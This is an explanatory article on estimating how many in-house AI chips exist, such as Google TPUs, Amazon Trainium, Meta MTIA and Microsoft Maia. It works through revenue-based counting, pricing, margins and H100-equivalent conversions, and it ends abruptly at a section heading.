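# Counting In-House AI Chips: Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium, Meta MTIA and Their Place in a Global Compute Inventory

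## What are in-house AI chips, and what does it mean to count them?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work. Companies use accelerators for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users. Nvidia, the largest supplier, mainly sells merchant chips, meaning chips offered on the open market to many buyers. An in-house chip is one that a single company designs, or pays a partner to design, chiefly for its own data centres. The industry also calls it a custom accelerator, an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) or an XPU. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft run the big in-house programmes. All four are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that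 Nvidia still held about 70% of the AI chip market in spring 2026, but it also quotes a forecast that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of that year's AI server shipments.

Nvidia's chip sales appear in its accounts, but when Google installs a TPU in its own data center, there is no sale to a final customer to record. Google also does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so outsiders have to infer the number from evidence about their manufacture.

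The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI chip sales, treats the total quantity of chips and its growth as a key factor in how much AI research, training and deployment can happen. Anyone studying the pace of AI therefore wants a running total. People who propose an official chip register or a negotiated pause on AI computing also need one, because verifying a limit on chips requires counting them.

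### The four main families

Google has the oldest programme. Its chief technologist for AI infrastructure traced the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) back more than a decade, to Google's own need for voice recognition and translation (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google now trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs and rents the chips to cloud customers. Some customers have recently begun to install TPUs in their own data centres.

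The seventh generation, Ironwood, entered preview in November 2025. Google introduced the eighth in April 2026 as two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, and Vahdat promised in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that they would be generally available "later this year". In November Google added two variants, TPU 8tx for confidential work on sensitive data and TPU 8i Max for models that must hold very long documents or histories in memory (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). Three days later, a table in Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* still listed all four as "coming soon", and NAND Research had expected general availability only in late 2027. Ironwood is therefore the safest choice for Google's current TPU, though eighth-generation chips may already exist. Epoch AI's database methodology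 reports that TPU production usually begins before or around the preview announcement, so a count of chips made can include a generation that customers cannot yet rent.

Amazon's chips come from Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought in 2015. Amazon sold two lines through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS): Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training. By late 2025 Trainium was also handling much of Amazon's inference, and The Next Platform inferred from this that Amazon was sidelining Inferentia (*AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*). The current generation, Trainium3, has been generally available since December 2025. Amazon put a companion system, Trainium3SR, into limited preview on December 1, 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in a keynote that racks of Trainium4 should start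 "landing in production" in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Amazon also plans to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*).

Meta's in-house chips are called MTIA, short for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes their main job as running the ranking and recommendation models behind Meta's advertisements and feeds, which are quite different from chatbots. The older MTIA 100 and 200 do inference. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026), written by Meta engineers, presents the 300 as the company's first training chip, again for ranking and recommendation. New models are arriving so quickly that "current generation" is hard to define. In July 2026, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a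 Reuters report that a new MTIA chip was two months from production. In mid-September, Meta was testing the MTIA 450, codenamed Arke, for use in 2027, according to *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (The News International, 2026).

Microsoft's Maia is in practice the youngest of the four programmes, because its first chip, Maia 100, reportedly never ran production AI services at scale. Microsoft began deploying Maia 200 in January 2026, and by May the chip was serving OpenAI models and Microsoft's Copilot assistant from a data centre in Des Moines, Tom's Hardware reported.

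### One chip, from drawing to data centre

Following a single Ironwood chip from its design onward shows most of why in-house chips are hard to count. Google's engineers first decide on the architecture, which covers how many matrix units the chip has, how much memory it can reach and how it connects to neighbouring chips. This work is a staff cost inside Google and produces no sales figure.

Broadcom, the main design partner, turns the architecture into a physical layout that a factory can manufacture. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, also worked on Ironwood. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom also places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (contract chipmaker) that produces nearly all the chips discussed here, and Google buys the TPUs from Broadcom. Broadcom therefore pays TSMC at this stage, and the order may not name Google.

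TSMC prints many copies of the design on a round wafer of silicon and cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of circuitry. Some dies have defects, and the share that works is called the yield. For Ironwood, TSMC uses a packaging process called CoWoS to mount two compute dies side by side with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), making one package with 192 gigabytes of memory. TSMC publishes its total revenue but not the number of TPUs it makes. Analysts estimate how it divides its packaging capacity, and Tom's Hardware puts Broadcom's share at about 15%, or some 150,000 wafers, and Nvidia's at roughly 60%. Broadcom's share covers every customer whose chips it orders, including Meta, so it gives only a rough indication of how many TPUs are made.

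After the package is fitted with a circuit board and power delivery and tested, Broadcom sells the finished module to Google. Epoch AI estimates the price at around $12,000, with wide uncertainty in both directions. This sale is normally the only time one company pays another for a complete Ironwood accelerator. It is also the step with the best public record, because Broadcom is publicly traded and reports its AI semiconductor revenue every quarter. However, that revenue includes networking equipment and other customers' accelerators, and Google does not publish its side of the transaction.

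After that, the accounts no longer list the chip separately. Google mounts it in a server beside an ordinary processor, fits the servers into racks, and links up to 9,216 Ironwood chips into a "superpod" that can work on one job. Outside customers pay Google Cloud for hours of TPU use, which gives little indication of how many chips supply those hours. The buildings that house the chips are easier to observe. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates the number of chips at two Amazon campuses from satellite data and company statements.

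Trainium goes through the same stages as the TPU, but Annapurna does so much of the work that Amazon's outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn far less from it than Broadcom earns from the TPU. Lower earnings per chip make a partner's revenue less useful for estimating chip volume.

### Why Nvidia is easier

Nvidia designs, orders and sells its chips, and reports the revenue. Its "Compute" revenue, which is mostly from AI hardware and excludes most networking gear, was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next three quarters. To estimate how many chips were sold, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. Journalists and analysts have reported many prices, though these are not official.

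Estimates of Nvidia's totals can also be checked against the company's own figures. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals through October of that year, excluding China: 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, about 8% above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, about 15% below it.

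The estimates missed even though the inputs were very good. Huang also put Hopper's revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU. Epoch AI estimated about $126 billion from Nvidia's accounts. That is 5 million GPUs at $25,000 each, a million more than Huang stated, or 4.2 million at an average closer to $30,000. Some of the excess may come from server parts sold with the GPUs, cheaper chips that the model leaves out, or Huang's rounding. Epoch AI reasonably did not try to explain the difference fully, since the totals were close.

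The same method of dividing revenue by price is less reliable for TPUs. The revenue belongs to a partner with several customers, the price is a model estimate, and Google has not published a total to check the result against. An estimate made this way is unlikely to be accurate to within 15%.

### Dies, packages and working chips

Huang's actual figure for Blackwell was 6 million GPUs, but he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. Customers order Blackwells by the package, and each package has one set of specifications, so the total in the unit everyone else uses was 3 million. Multiplying 6 million by the specifications of a full package would overstate Nvidia's output of its newest chip by a factor of two.

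In-house chips have the same problem. One million Ironwoods contain two million compute dies. TPU 8i Max is more confusing because each package holds two TPU 8i chips, which Google lists as a separate product, so 100,000 TPU 8i Maxes can also be counted as 200,000 TPU 8i chips. Either count is defensible if it is multiplied by the specification for the same unit.

The package is the natural unit for an inventory, but a count can include packages at different stages. A package that has left TSMC may still be waiting for a board or a test. A delivered chip has reached its owner, but it is operational only once it is installed, powered and usable, which requires a finished building, cooling and an electricity supply. Chips therefore appear in packaging orders before they are delivered, and they are delivered before they are operational.

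Epoch AI aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are online, but acknowledges that the evidence for different designers does not always match that aim. Its TPU figures, for example, reflect how many chips Broadcom has produced. Owners' statements can also be ambiguous. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running.

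These distinctions matter more the faster a fleet grows. Suppose a fleet doubles every year and each chip is switched on three months after delivery. The operational fleet today is then the delivered fleet of three months ago, which was smaller by a factor of 2 to the power ¼, or about 1.19. Even an accurate count of deliveries would exceed the number of working chips by about 19%. If the fleet had stopped growing, the delay would make no difference.

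Sales and deliveries are flows, measured over a quarter or a year, while the installed stock is everything still in service on a given date. Calculating the stock from the flows means adding up past shipments and subtracting the chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this causes little error for now because shipments are growing fast. If shipments double each year, the last two years account for three quarters of all the chips ever shipped, and few owners scrap an accelerator that young. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the computing power in its cumulative total was sold in 2025. The omission will matter more if growth slows and the large numbers of chips sold in 2024 and 2025 reach the end of their service.

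### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A million Trainium2 chips and a million Ironwoods are very different amounts of computing, so a global total needs a common measure. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the conversion is

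H100e = number of chips × (one chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion).

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation. Epoch AI chose that precision because AI companies now use it widely for inference and the major laboratories use it for training. The calculation must also use the "dense" rating. Nvidia advertises a second figure, twice as high, for matrices in which half the entries are zero, and confusing the two would halve or double the result.

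An Ironwood performs 4,614 trillion such operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 gives 2.33, so a million Ironwoods are about 2.3 million H100e. A Trainium2 is about 66% of an H100, so a million are about 660,000 H100e. Ten Ironwoods count for about as much as 35 Trainium2 chips. The table applies the same division to other chips. For Meta, it uses the MTIA 400, part of the series that Meta announced in March 2026. The last column shows each chip's memory divided by its H100e.

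| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip | HBM (gigabytes) | HBM per H100e (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 | 80 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 | 141 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 4,614 | 2.33 | 192 | 82 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,300 | 0.66 | about 96 | about 145 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 1.27 | 144 | 113 |
| Meta MTIA 400 | 6,000 | 3.03 | 288 | 95 |
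| Microsoft Maia 200 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 216 | 85 |

The conversion also shows the size of the Blackwell confusion. A Blackwell GPU performs roughly 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 2.5 H100e, so 3 million packages are about 7.6 million H100e. Six million packages would have been 15 million H100e. The difference is not far short of all the AI computing power sold in 2025 by the designers Epoch AI covers, which it estimates at over 10 million H100e.

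A newer source of error is the move to 4-bit numbers. Google advertised 121 exaflops (121 million trillion operations per second) for a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, and "nearly 3x" the computing performance of a pod of the previous generation, Ironwood. The 121 exaflops work out to 12,600 trillion operations per second per chip, which Tom's Hardware lists as the 4-bit rating. An Ironwood pod reaches 42.5 exaflops at 8 bits. The ratio is 2.8, so the advertised gain appears to compare 4-bit work with 8-bit work. Chips usually run half as fast when the numbers are twice as wide. If TPU 8t follows that rule, it performs 6,300 trillion 8-bit operations per second and counts as 3.2 H100e, about 1.4 times an Ironwood. Using the advertised figure in the formula would give 6.4 H100e.

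Even a correct conversion measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 76% more memory, so both count as exactly one H100e. An Amazon fleet of Trainium2 chips has about 80% more memory than an H100 fleet with the same H100e total, which helps with large models because their data must be stored close to the processor. The conversion also leaves out how well chips work together over a network, which determines how much computing a large training run can get from them. Nvidia's most common Blackwell system connects 72 GPUs in a rack, while Google's superpod connects thousands of TPUs.

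How much of its peak rate a chip delivers in practice depends partly on software. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that TPUs sustain about 90% of their peak on the transformer models behind today's chatbots, against 70% to 80% for GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. Those figures are high for either chip. If they are right, an Ironwood does the work of about 2.8 H100s, rather than the 2.3 its peak rate implies. A company whose programs all assume Nvidia's software cannot run them on an Ironwood until someone rewrites them.

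A chip's speed in use can differ greatly from its rated arithmetic speed, as Amazon's Trainium3SR shows. It pairs Trainium3 with a second chip built around SRAM, a very fast memory that sits on the processor itself. Dotson reported that Amazon's language model Ergo produces 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair, chiefly because the data no longer has to travel to separate memory. A total in H100e doesn't account for that saving, and whoever keeps the total must also decide whether to count the SRAM chip as a separate accelerator or as part of the Trainium3 beside it.

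## How many TPUs can be inferred from Broadcom's revenue?

Anyone who knew how much of Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue came from TPUs, and what Google paid for each one, could find the number of chips by dividing. Epoch AI does this calculation with estimates:

TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × accelerator share × Google's share ÷ average price of a TPU

Neither company publishes the price, so Epoch AI estimates that too:

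price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Gross margin is the share of the selling price that Broadcom keeps after paying for production. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

Broadcom reports only one of these inputs, its AI revenue, as an exact figure. Epoch AI gives each of the others a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which many times over draws a value from each range and calculates the number of chips. The published estimate is the median result, with a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the results.

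### How much Google spends

Broadcom's executives said on earnings calls that accelerators made up roughly 65–70% of AI revenue in 2024 and 2025, and networking made up the rest. AI revenue in fiscal 2024 was $12.2 billion, so accelerators brought in about $8 billion to $8.5 billion.

Broadcom had two main accelerator customers, Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google, or about 88% of accelerator revenue.

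Broadcom's AI revenue rose 65% to $20 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. Broadcom said that accelerators made up 65% of AI revenue in the third quarter. Applying that share to the whole year gives $13 billion in accelerator revenue.

Epoch AI then estimated Google's spending in several ways. If Google's TPU purchases grew by about 75%, as its total capital expenditure did, they reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Estimates that Google accounted for about 90% of Broadcom's accelerator revenue give roughly $12 billion. HSBC forecast a 78% share for 2026, when Broadcom would be supplying more companies. Epoch AI infers that the 2025 share could have been 85% or more, which would mean at least $11 billion. Other analysts' figures range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

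These estimates agree well, but they are probably not independent, since analysts listen to the same earnings calls. The top of the range looks too high, because if Google had spent $13 billion, Meta and Broadcom's other customers would have bought nothing. Still, $12 billion is unlikely to be wrong by much more than 10%.

The accelerator share has been less steady in 2026. Networking was one third of AI revenue in the first fiscal quarter, according to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls, and Broadcom told investors to expect about 40% in the second. That would have reduced accelerators to about 60%. In the third quarter they rose to 73%, according to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026). Using 60% for that quarter would have underestimated accelerator revenue, and therefore the number of chips, by 18%.

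### What Google pays for each chip

To estimate the manufacturing cost, Epoch AI adds up a bill of materials with four parts:

- **Silicon.** This is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working dies it yields. In a related study of chip components, Epoch AI puts a wafer at about $20,000 for TSMC's 3-nanometre process and $17,500 for its 5-nanometre process.
- **Memory.** This is the chip's HBM capacity multiplied by a price per gigabyte.
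- **Packaging.** This is the cost of TSMC's CoWoS process for each package.
- **Auxiliary parts.** These are the circuit board, the power delivery, and the work of assembly and testing.

The cost per TPU excludes networking equipment because Broadcom reports that revenue separately. Including the equipment would overstate the cost of each TPU and so make the estimated total too low.

| TPU generation | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google (range) | Price to Google (median) |
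|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

The letters mark different product lines. Epoch AI describes the "e" chips as cost-optimised and mainly for inference, and the v5p as a larger training chip with much more memory. Ironwood costs nearly three times as much to make as a v6e.

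Broadcom has never published its margin on TPUs, and its hints do not all agree. In early 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall gross margin, then about 75%. In 2025 Broadcom consistently said accelerator margins were below the company average, and hinted that they were also below the average for its semiconductor business, which was in the mid to high 60s. The bank UBS estimated 55%. When an analyst suggested 45–50% on the call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan firmly rejected the figure and said AI margins would be fairly consistent with the rest of the semiconductor business.

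Epoch AI settled on a margin of about 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%. Its median prices for v5e and later chips imply about 57.5%, the middle of that range. The latest evidence is consistent with this range but does not narrow it. Millward reported that growing accelerator sales had lowered Broadcom's overall margin, which means only that accelerators have lower margins than the company's other products.

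The estimated chip count depends heavily on the assumed margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. A billion dollars therefore buys 100,000 chips at 50%, 70,000 at 65%, and 50,000 at the 75% that Tan's 2024 remark implied. Each extra percentage point of margin lowers the count by 2,000 chips, but raising Google's share of accelerator revenue from 85% to 90% increases the count by only 6%.

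Outside estimates partly support Epoch AI's prices. One semiconductor research firm estimated $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e, all close to Epoch AI's medians. For Ironwood, the same firm estimated only $8,000, while an analyst estimated $13,000 and the news outlet The Information reported $12,000. If $8,000 is right, each billion dollars spent on Ironwoods bought about 47% more chips than Epoch AI assumes. But at Epoch AI's estimated manufacturing cost of about $5,000, Broadcom's margin would then be only 37%, well below the range that Tan rejected as too low. The $8,000 price could be right only if the chip costs less to make than Epoch AI estimates, or if the price covers less than a complete module.

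A remark by Tan on Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call makes the second possibility worth considering. According to Millward, Tan said that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers. He was explaining why a memory shortage could delay the use of Broadcom's chips, so he may have meant only the ordinary memory elsewhere in a server. If he also meant HBM, Epoch AI's price is much too high. Epoch AI prices HBM at $10 to $20 a gigabyte, so Ironwood's 192 gigabytes account for around $2,900 of the chip's $5,000 cost. Without the HBM, and with the same margin, Broadcom would charge about $5,100 per chip, and a billion dollars would buy more than twice as many chips.

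In a middle case, Broadcom buys the memory and passes it on to Google without a markup. The price would then be about $8,000, which happens to match the low outside estimate. The two higher estimates for Ironwood favour Epoch AI's approach, unless they describe Google's total cost per chip rather than what it pays Broadcom. The published range of margins doesn't cover an uncertainty this large.

### Fiscal 2025, worked through

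The last step for fiscal 2025 is to divide $12 billion by the average price of a TPU, which depends on the production mix. Epoch AI's quarterly table, from January 2026, lists each generation separately. Over roughly the same twelve months, its rows add up to about 2.7 million TPUs. Nearly four fifths of them are v6e, about 10% are v5e, 8% are v5p and 3% are Ironwood. At that mix the average price is about $4,300, and

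$12 billion ÷ $4,300 = 2.8 million TPUs.

The gap between 2.7 and 2.8 million comes from rounding and from splitting a calendar quarter to fit Broadcom's fiscal year. The table's rows add up to about 2.3 million H100e of computing power.

The average price must be weighted by each generation's share of the chips rather than its share of the spending. If half the chips are v6e and half are Ironwood, the average price is about $7,900, and a billion dollars buys 127,000 chips. If half the money goes to each generation instead, a billion dollars buys 166,000 chips, because v6e chips cost much less.

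Dates can also cause errors, because Broadcom's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters. Its fiscal 2025 ended on November 2, 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts between the two by assuming a constant rate of sales within each period, which is slightly wrong whenever sales are growing or one chip is replacing another. The table's row for October to December 2025 covers only the days up to November 2 and contains 285,000 TPUs. The four quarters labelled 2025 therefore add up to 2.35 million TPUs but leave out almost two months of production.

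### Which generation did the money buy?

Google does not publish its production mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. They describe a production line that makes "one chip at a time". Google's suppliers switch quickly between generations, as they did from v5e to v6e in late 2024, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Epoch AI assumes that the smaller inference chips and the larger training chips are made on separate, parallel lines.

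Announcements can show roughly when a chip entered production, although the v5e was already in meaningful production several months before its preview in August 2023. Announcements don't show how many of each chip were made when several generations were in production together.

The table shows what a billion dollars buys at Epoch AI's median prices. The H100e per chip comes from the same quarterly data.

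| TPU generation | Median price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,704 | 370,000 | 0.20 | 73,000 |
| v5p | $6,022 | 166,000 | 0.46 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $4,059 | 246,000 | 0.93 | 229,000 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $11,737 | 85,000 | 2.33 | 199,000 |

Moving a billion dollars from v5e to v6e lowers the number of chips by a third and triples the computing power. Moving it from v6e to Ironwood lowers the number of chips by almost two thirds but the computing power by only 13%. An error in the mix can therefore make one total badly wrong while barely changing the other, depending on which generations it involves. Ironwood gives slightly less rated arithmetic per dollar than v6e because its price also covers more memory and more complex packaging, which an H100e total doesn't measure.

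Epoch AI revised its model on January 29, 2026, after experts told its researchers that new generations took over faster than the model assumed. The revised version starts v5e production earlier and ends it by the end of 2024, gives v5p a larger share in 2024, and makes v6e the dominant chip by the first quarter of 2025. Mostly because of the difference between v5e and v6e, the estimated computing power of all TPUs rose by 36%, while the number of chips rose by only 5.28% and their total cost by 2.73%.

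Moving money from v5e to v6e would by itself have reduced the estimated number of chips, since a v6e costs 50% more, but two other changes raised it. Epoch AI lowered the top of its margin range from 70% to 65% for the years after fiscal 2023, which moves the middle of the range from 60% to 57.5% and makes each chip about 6% cheaper in those years. It also replaced some early v4 production with v5e, a cheaper chip. These effects roughly cancelled out in the number of chips, but total computing power rose because a v6e does more than four times the work of a v5e. The average TPU in the revised estimate was 29% more powerful than before and about 2% cheaper.

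Google's revenue figures and Broadcom's accounts had not changed. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a 36% revision is within the stated uncertainty. But the revision covered most of that margin, and it came from the input with the least public evidence.

### The estimate for early 2026

Epoch AI later estimated TPU production for January to March 2026, because it needed the figure for its study of chip components. It started from Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for the second quarter of fiscal 2026:

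- Taking off 40% for networking leaves $6.42 billion for accelerators.
- Assuming that Google accounts for 85% of this gives $5.46 billion for TPUs.
- Running the figure through the price and mix model gives 441,000 TPUs for the calendar quarter, with an interval of 261,000 to 628,000.

The estimate consists of 310,000 Ironwoods and 131,000 v6e chips, or 441,000 in total. The January table lists 781,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2025. On these figures, the number of chips fell by 44% in half a year, while computing power rose by 6%, from about 796,000 to 844,000 H100e. Google was buying fewer chips because each one was much more powerful.

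At Epoch AI's median prices, this mix costs about $9,500 per chip on average, so $5.46 billion should buy around 577,000 TPUs, not 441,000. Part of the gap arises because Broadcom's second fiscal quarter ran from February 2 to May 3, 2026, while the estimate covers January to March. About a third of the days from January to March fall in the previous fiscal quarter, when AI revenue was $8.4 billion. Weighting the two quarters by days, with an 85% share for Google in both, gives about $5.15 billion and 545,000 chips.

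That still leaves about 100,000 chips unexplained. The published mix would account for the whole $5.15 billion only if an Ironwood cost about $14,900, just above the top of Epoch AI's price range. All of these results are inside the published interval, but 441,000 looks low given Epoch AI's inputs.

The interval for the total is also probably wider than a 90% interval should be, if the other assumptions are right. Its lower end, 261,000, is the sum of the lower ends for Ironwood (232,000) and v6e (29,000), and its upper end is the sum of the two upper ends. The two counts are unlikely to both be at their low ends or both at their high ends, particularly because money spent on one chip is not available for the other.

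The v6e estimate ranges widely, from 29,000 to 229,000, because outsiders know little about the mix of chips. Epoch AI treats Ironwood as a training chip, which allows v6e production to continue alongside it. However, Tan has called Ironwood "optimized for inference workloads", according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. If Ironwood was replacing v6e, little v6e production may have been left by early 2026. Spending the v6e money on Ironwoods instead would reduce the total by 19%, from 441,000 to about 355,000 chips, but would reduce computing power by only 2%, so the H100e figure is safer to use for this quarter than the chip count.

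Broadcom's actual AI revenue was $10.8 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Using that figure instead of the forecast would raise the count by only 1%. The 40% share for networking was also a forecast, and the count is more sensitive to it. If accelerators made up 65% of AI revenue instead of 60%, the count would be 8% higher.

### More customers, less certainty

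Broadcom's AI revenue reached $16.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on August 2, and the company forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026). These are the latest figures available until Broadcom reports its fourth quarter on December 9, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). At 73% of AI revenue, accelerators brought in $12.2 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than Google spent on TPUs in all of fiscal 2025.

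The TPU share of that revenue is much harder to estimate than it was two years earlier. In 2024, subtracting Meta's reported spending left Google's. Broadcom now has six accelerator customers, including four large ones that it names: Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. One customer's reported spending is therefore no longer enough to work out what the others spent. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, began shipping in the third quarter. A new chip brings in revenue before outsiders have a good estimate of its price or volume, so the amount to subtract for it is a guess.

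Anthropic also complicates the calculation because it buys TPUs. Tan said Broadcom delivered Ironwoods "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google" during the quarter. Until then, Google's share of Broadcom's accelerator revenue was effectively the same as the TPU share. Now, counting TPUs requires the combined spending of Google and Anthropic, and finding out how many Google owns requires splitting that spending between them. Anthropic may also pay a different price per chip, especially if an order includes racks. Epoch AI has so far assigned all TPUs to Google and plans to revisit this as Broadcom sells to outside customers. It also intends to use an average price across all TPU buyers.

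The table shows how much the missing information affects the TPU count. Each count is one of three possible TPU shares of the third quarter's $12.2 billion, divided by Epoch AI's low, median or high price for Ironwood. For simplicity, the table assumes that all TPU revenue came from Ironwood.

| Price per Ironwood | TPUs are 60% of accelerator revenue | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,800 | 747,000 | 934,000 | 1,120,000 |
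| $12,000 | 610,000 | 763,000 | 915,000 |
| $14,700 | 498,000 | 622,000 | 747,000 |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest. A TPU share of 60% at the low price gives the same number of chips as a share of 90% at the high price, so even a reliable count of TPUs would not show which combination was right. The assumption that every chip was an Ironwood is also becoming less accurate, because Broadcom began production shipments of TPU 8i during the quarter. Tan said the new chip has more memory than Ironwood, which probably makes it more expensive, and there is no price estimate for it comparable to those for earlier generations.

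Google will remain a very large customer. In April 2026 it signed a long-term agreement with Broadcom covering several generations of TPUs and networking equipment, according to VectorShift. But Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest accelerator customer in 2027 and remain so in 2028, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If he is right, Google's share will be less than half in both years, because Anthropic's will be larger. Extending Epoch AI's 85% into 2027 would then overstate Google's purchases by at least 70%. The TPU share could still be high, since the computing capacity Anthropic gets from Broadcom also consists of TPUs.

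Broadcom's AI revenue is so large that a small error in the TPU share changes the chip count substantially. The company expects about $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027. If accelerators account for 70% of that, an error of one percentage point in the TPU share of accelerator revenue equals about $800 million, or 67,000 chips at Ironwood's median price. Even an exact breakdown of Broadcom's revenue would miss some TPUs, because Google is developing TPU 8t with MediaTek.

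## Why does partner revenue reveal less about chips made with Marvell, Alchip or MediaTek?

Epoch AI can estimate TPU volumes from Broadcom's revenue because Broadcom apparently buys most of what goes into a TPU and sells Google a finished module. Contracts with other design partners vary. Some partners buy the parts and resell them, while others do the design work and leave the hyperscaler to buy the parts, so their revenue per chip can differ by a factor of ten or more, even for identical chips.

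### One chip under five contracts

Suppose a hyperscaler wants 100,000 accelerators that each cost $3,000 to make: $600 for the compute dies, $1,500 for HBM, $700 for packaging, and $200 for the board and testing.

A hyperscaler could hire a full-service partner, as Google did with Broadcom. The partner orders the wafers, memory and packaging, then sells finished chips. At a 60% gross margin, a chip that costs the partner $3,000 would sell for $7,500. This is convenient but expensive, because the margin applies to the memory too. The hyperscaler pays $3,750 for memory that cost the partner $1,500. To avoid this, it can negotiate a lower margin, have the partner pass the memory on at cost, or buy the memory itself. A hyperscaler with a strong chip team can order everything directly and pay the partner a design fee, and perhaps a small fee per chip.

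The table shows what the partner would earn from the same 100,000 chips. The last column divides that revenue by $7,500, as an outsider would if they assumed a full-service contract.

| Contract | Charge per chip | Partner's revenue | Chips inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner buys all parts and earns a 60% margin | $7,500 | $750 million | 100,000 |
| Partner buys all parts and earns a 25% margin | $4,000 | $400 million | 53,000 |
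| Partner passes memory on at cost and earns 25% on the rest | $3,500 | $350 million | 47,000 |
| Hyperscaler buys memory; partner earns 25% on the rest | $2,000 | $200 million | 27,000 |
| Hyperscaler buys all parts | $200, plus a $40 million design fee | $60 million | 8,000 |

Accounting rules explain part of the spread. Under both American and international standards, a company that controls goods before delivering them records the full price as revenue, while a company that only arranges the purchase records just its fee. A partner that passes the memory on at cost makes the same $500 profit per chip as one that never handles it, but its revenue is 75% higher. A partner that starts buying the memory could therefore report much higher revenue without shipping more chips. Its gross margin would fall from 25% to 14%, which would hint at the change, but a price cut would also lower the margin.

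Design fees cause a different problem because they don't grow with the order. If the hyperscaler bought 200,000 chips under the last contract, the partner's revenue would rise only from $60 million to $80 million. Partners also usually record much of the fee during development, so an outsider who converted it into chips would count chips that hadn't been made yet.

### Amazon buys Trainium3 in two ways

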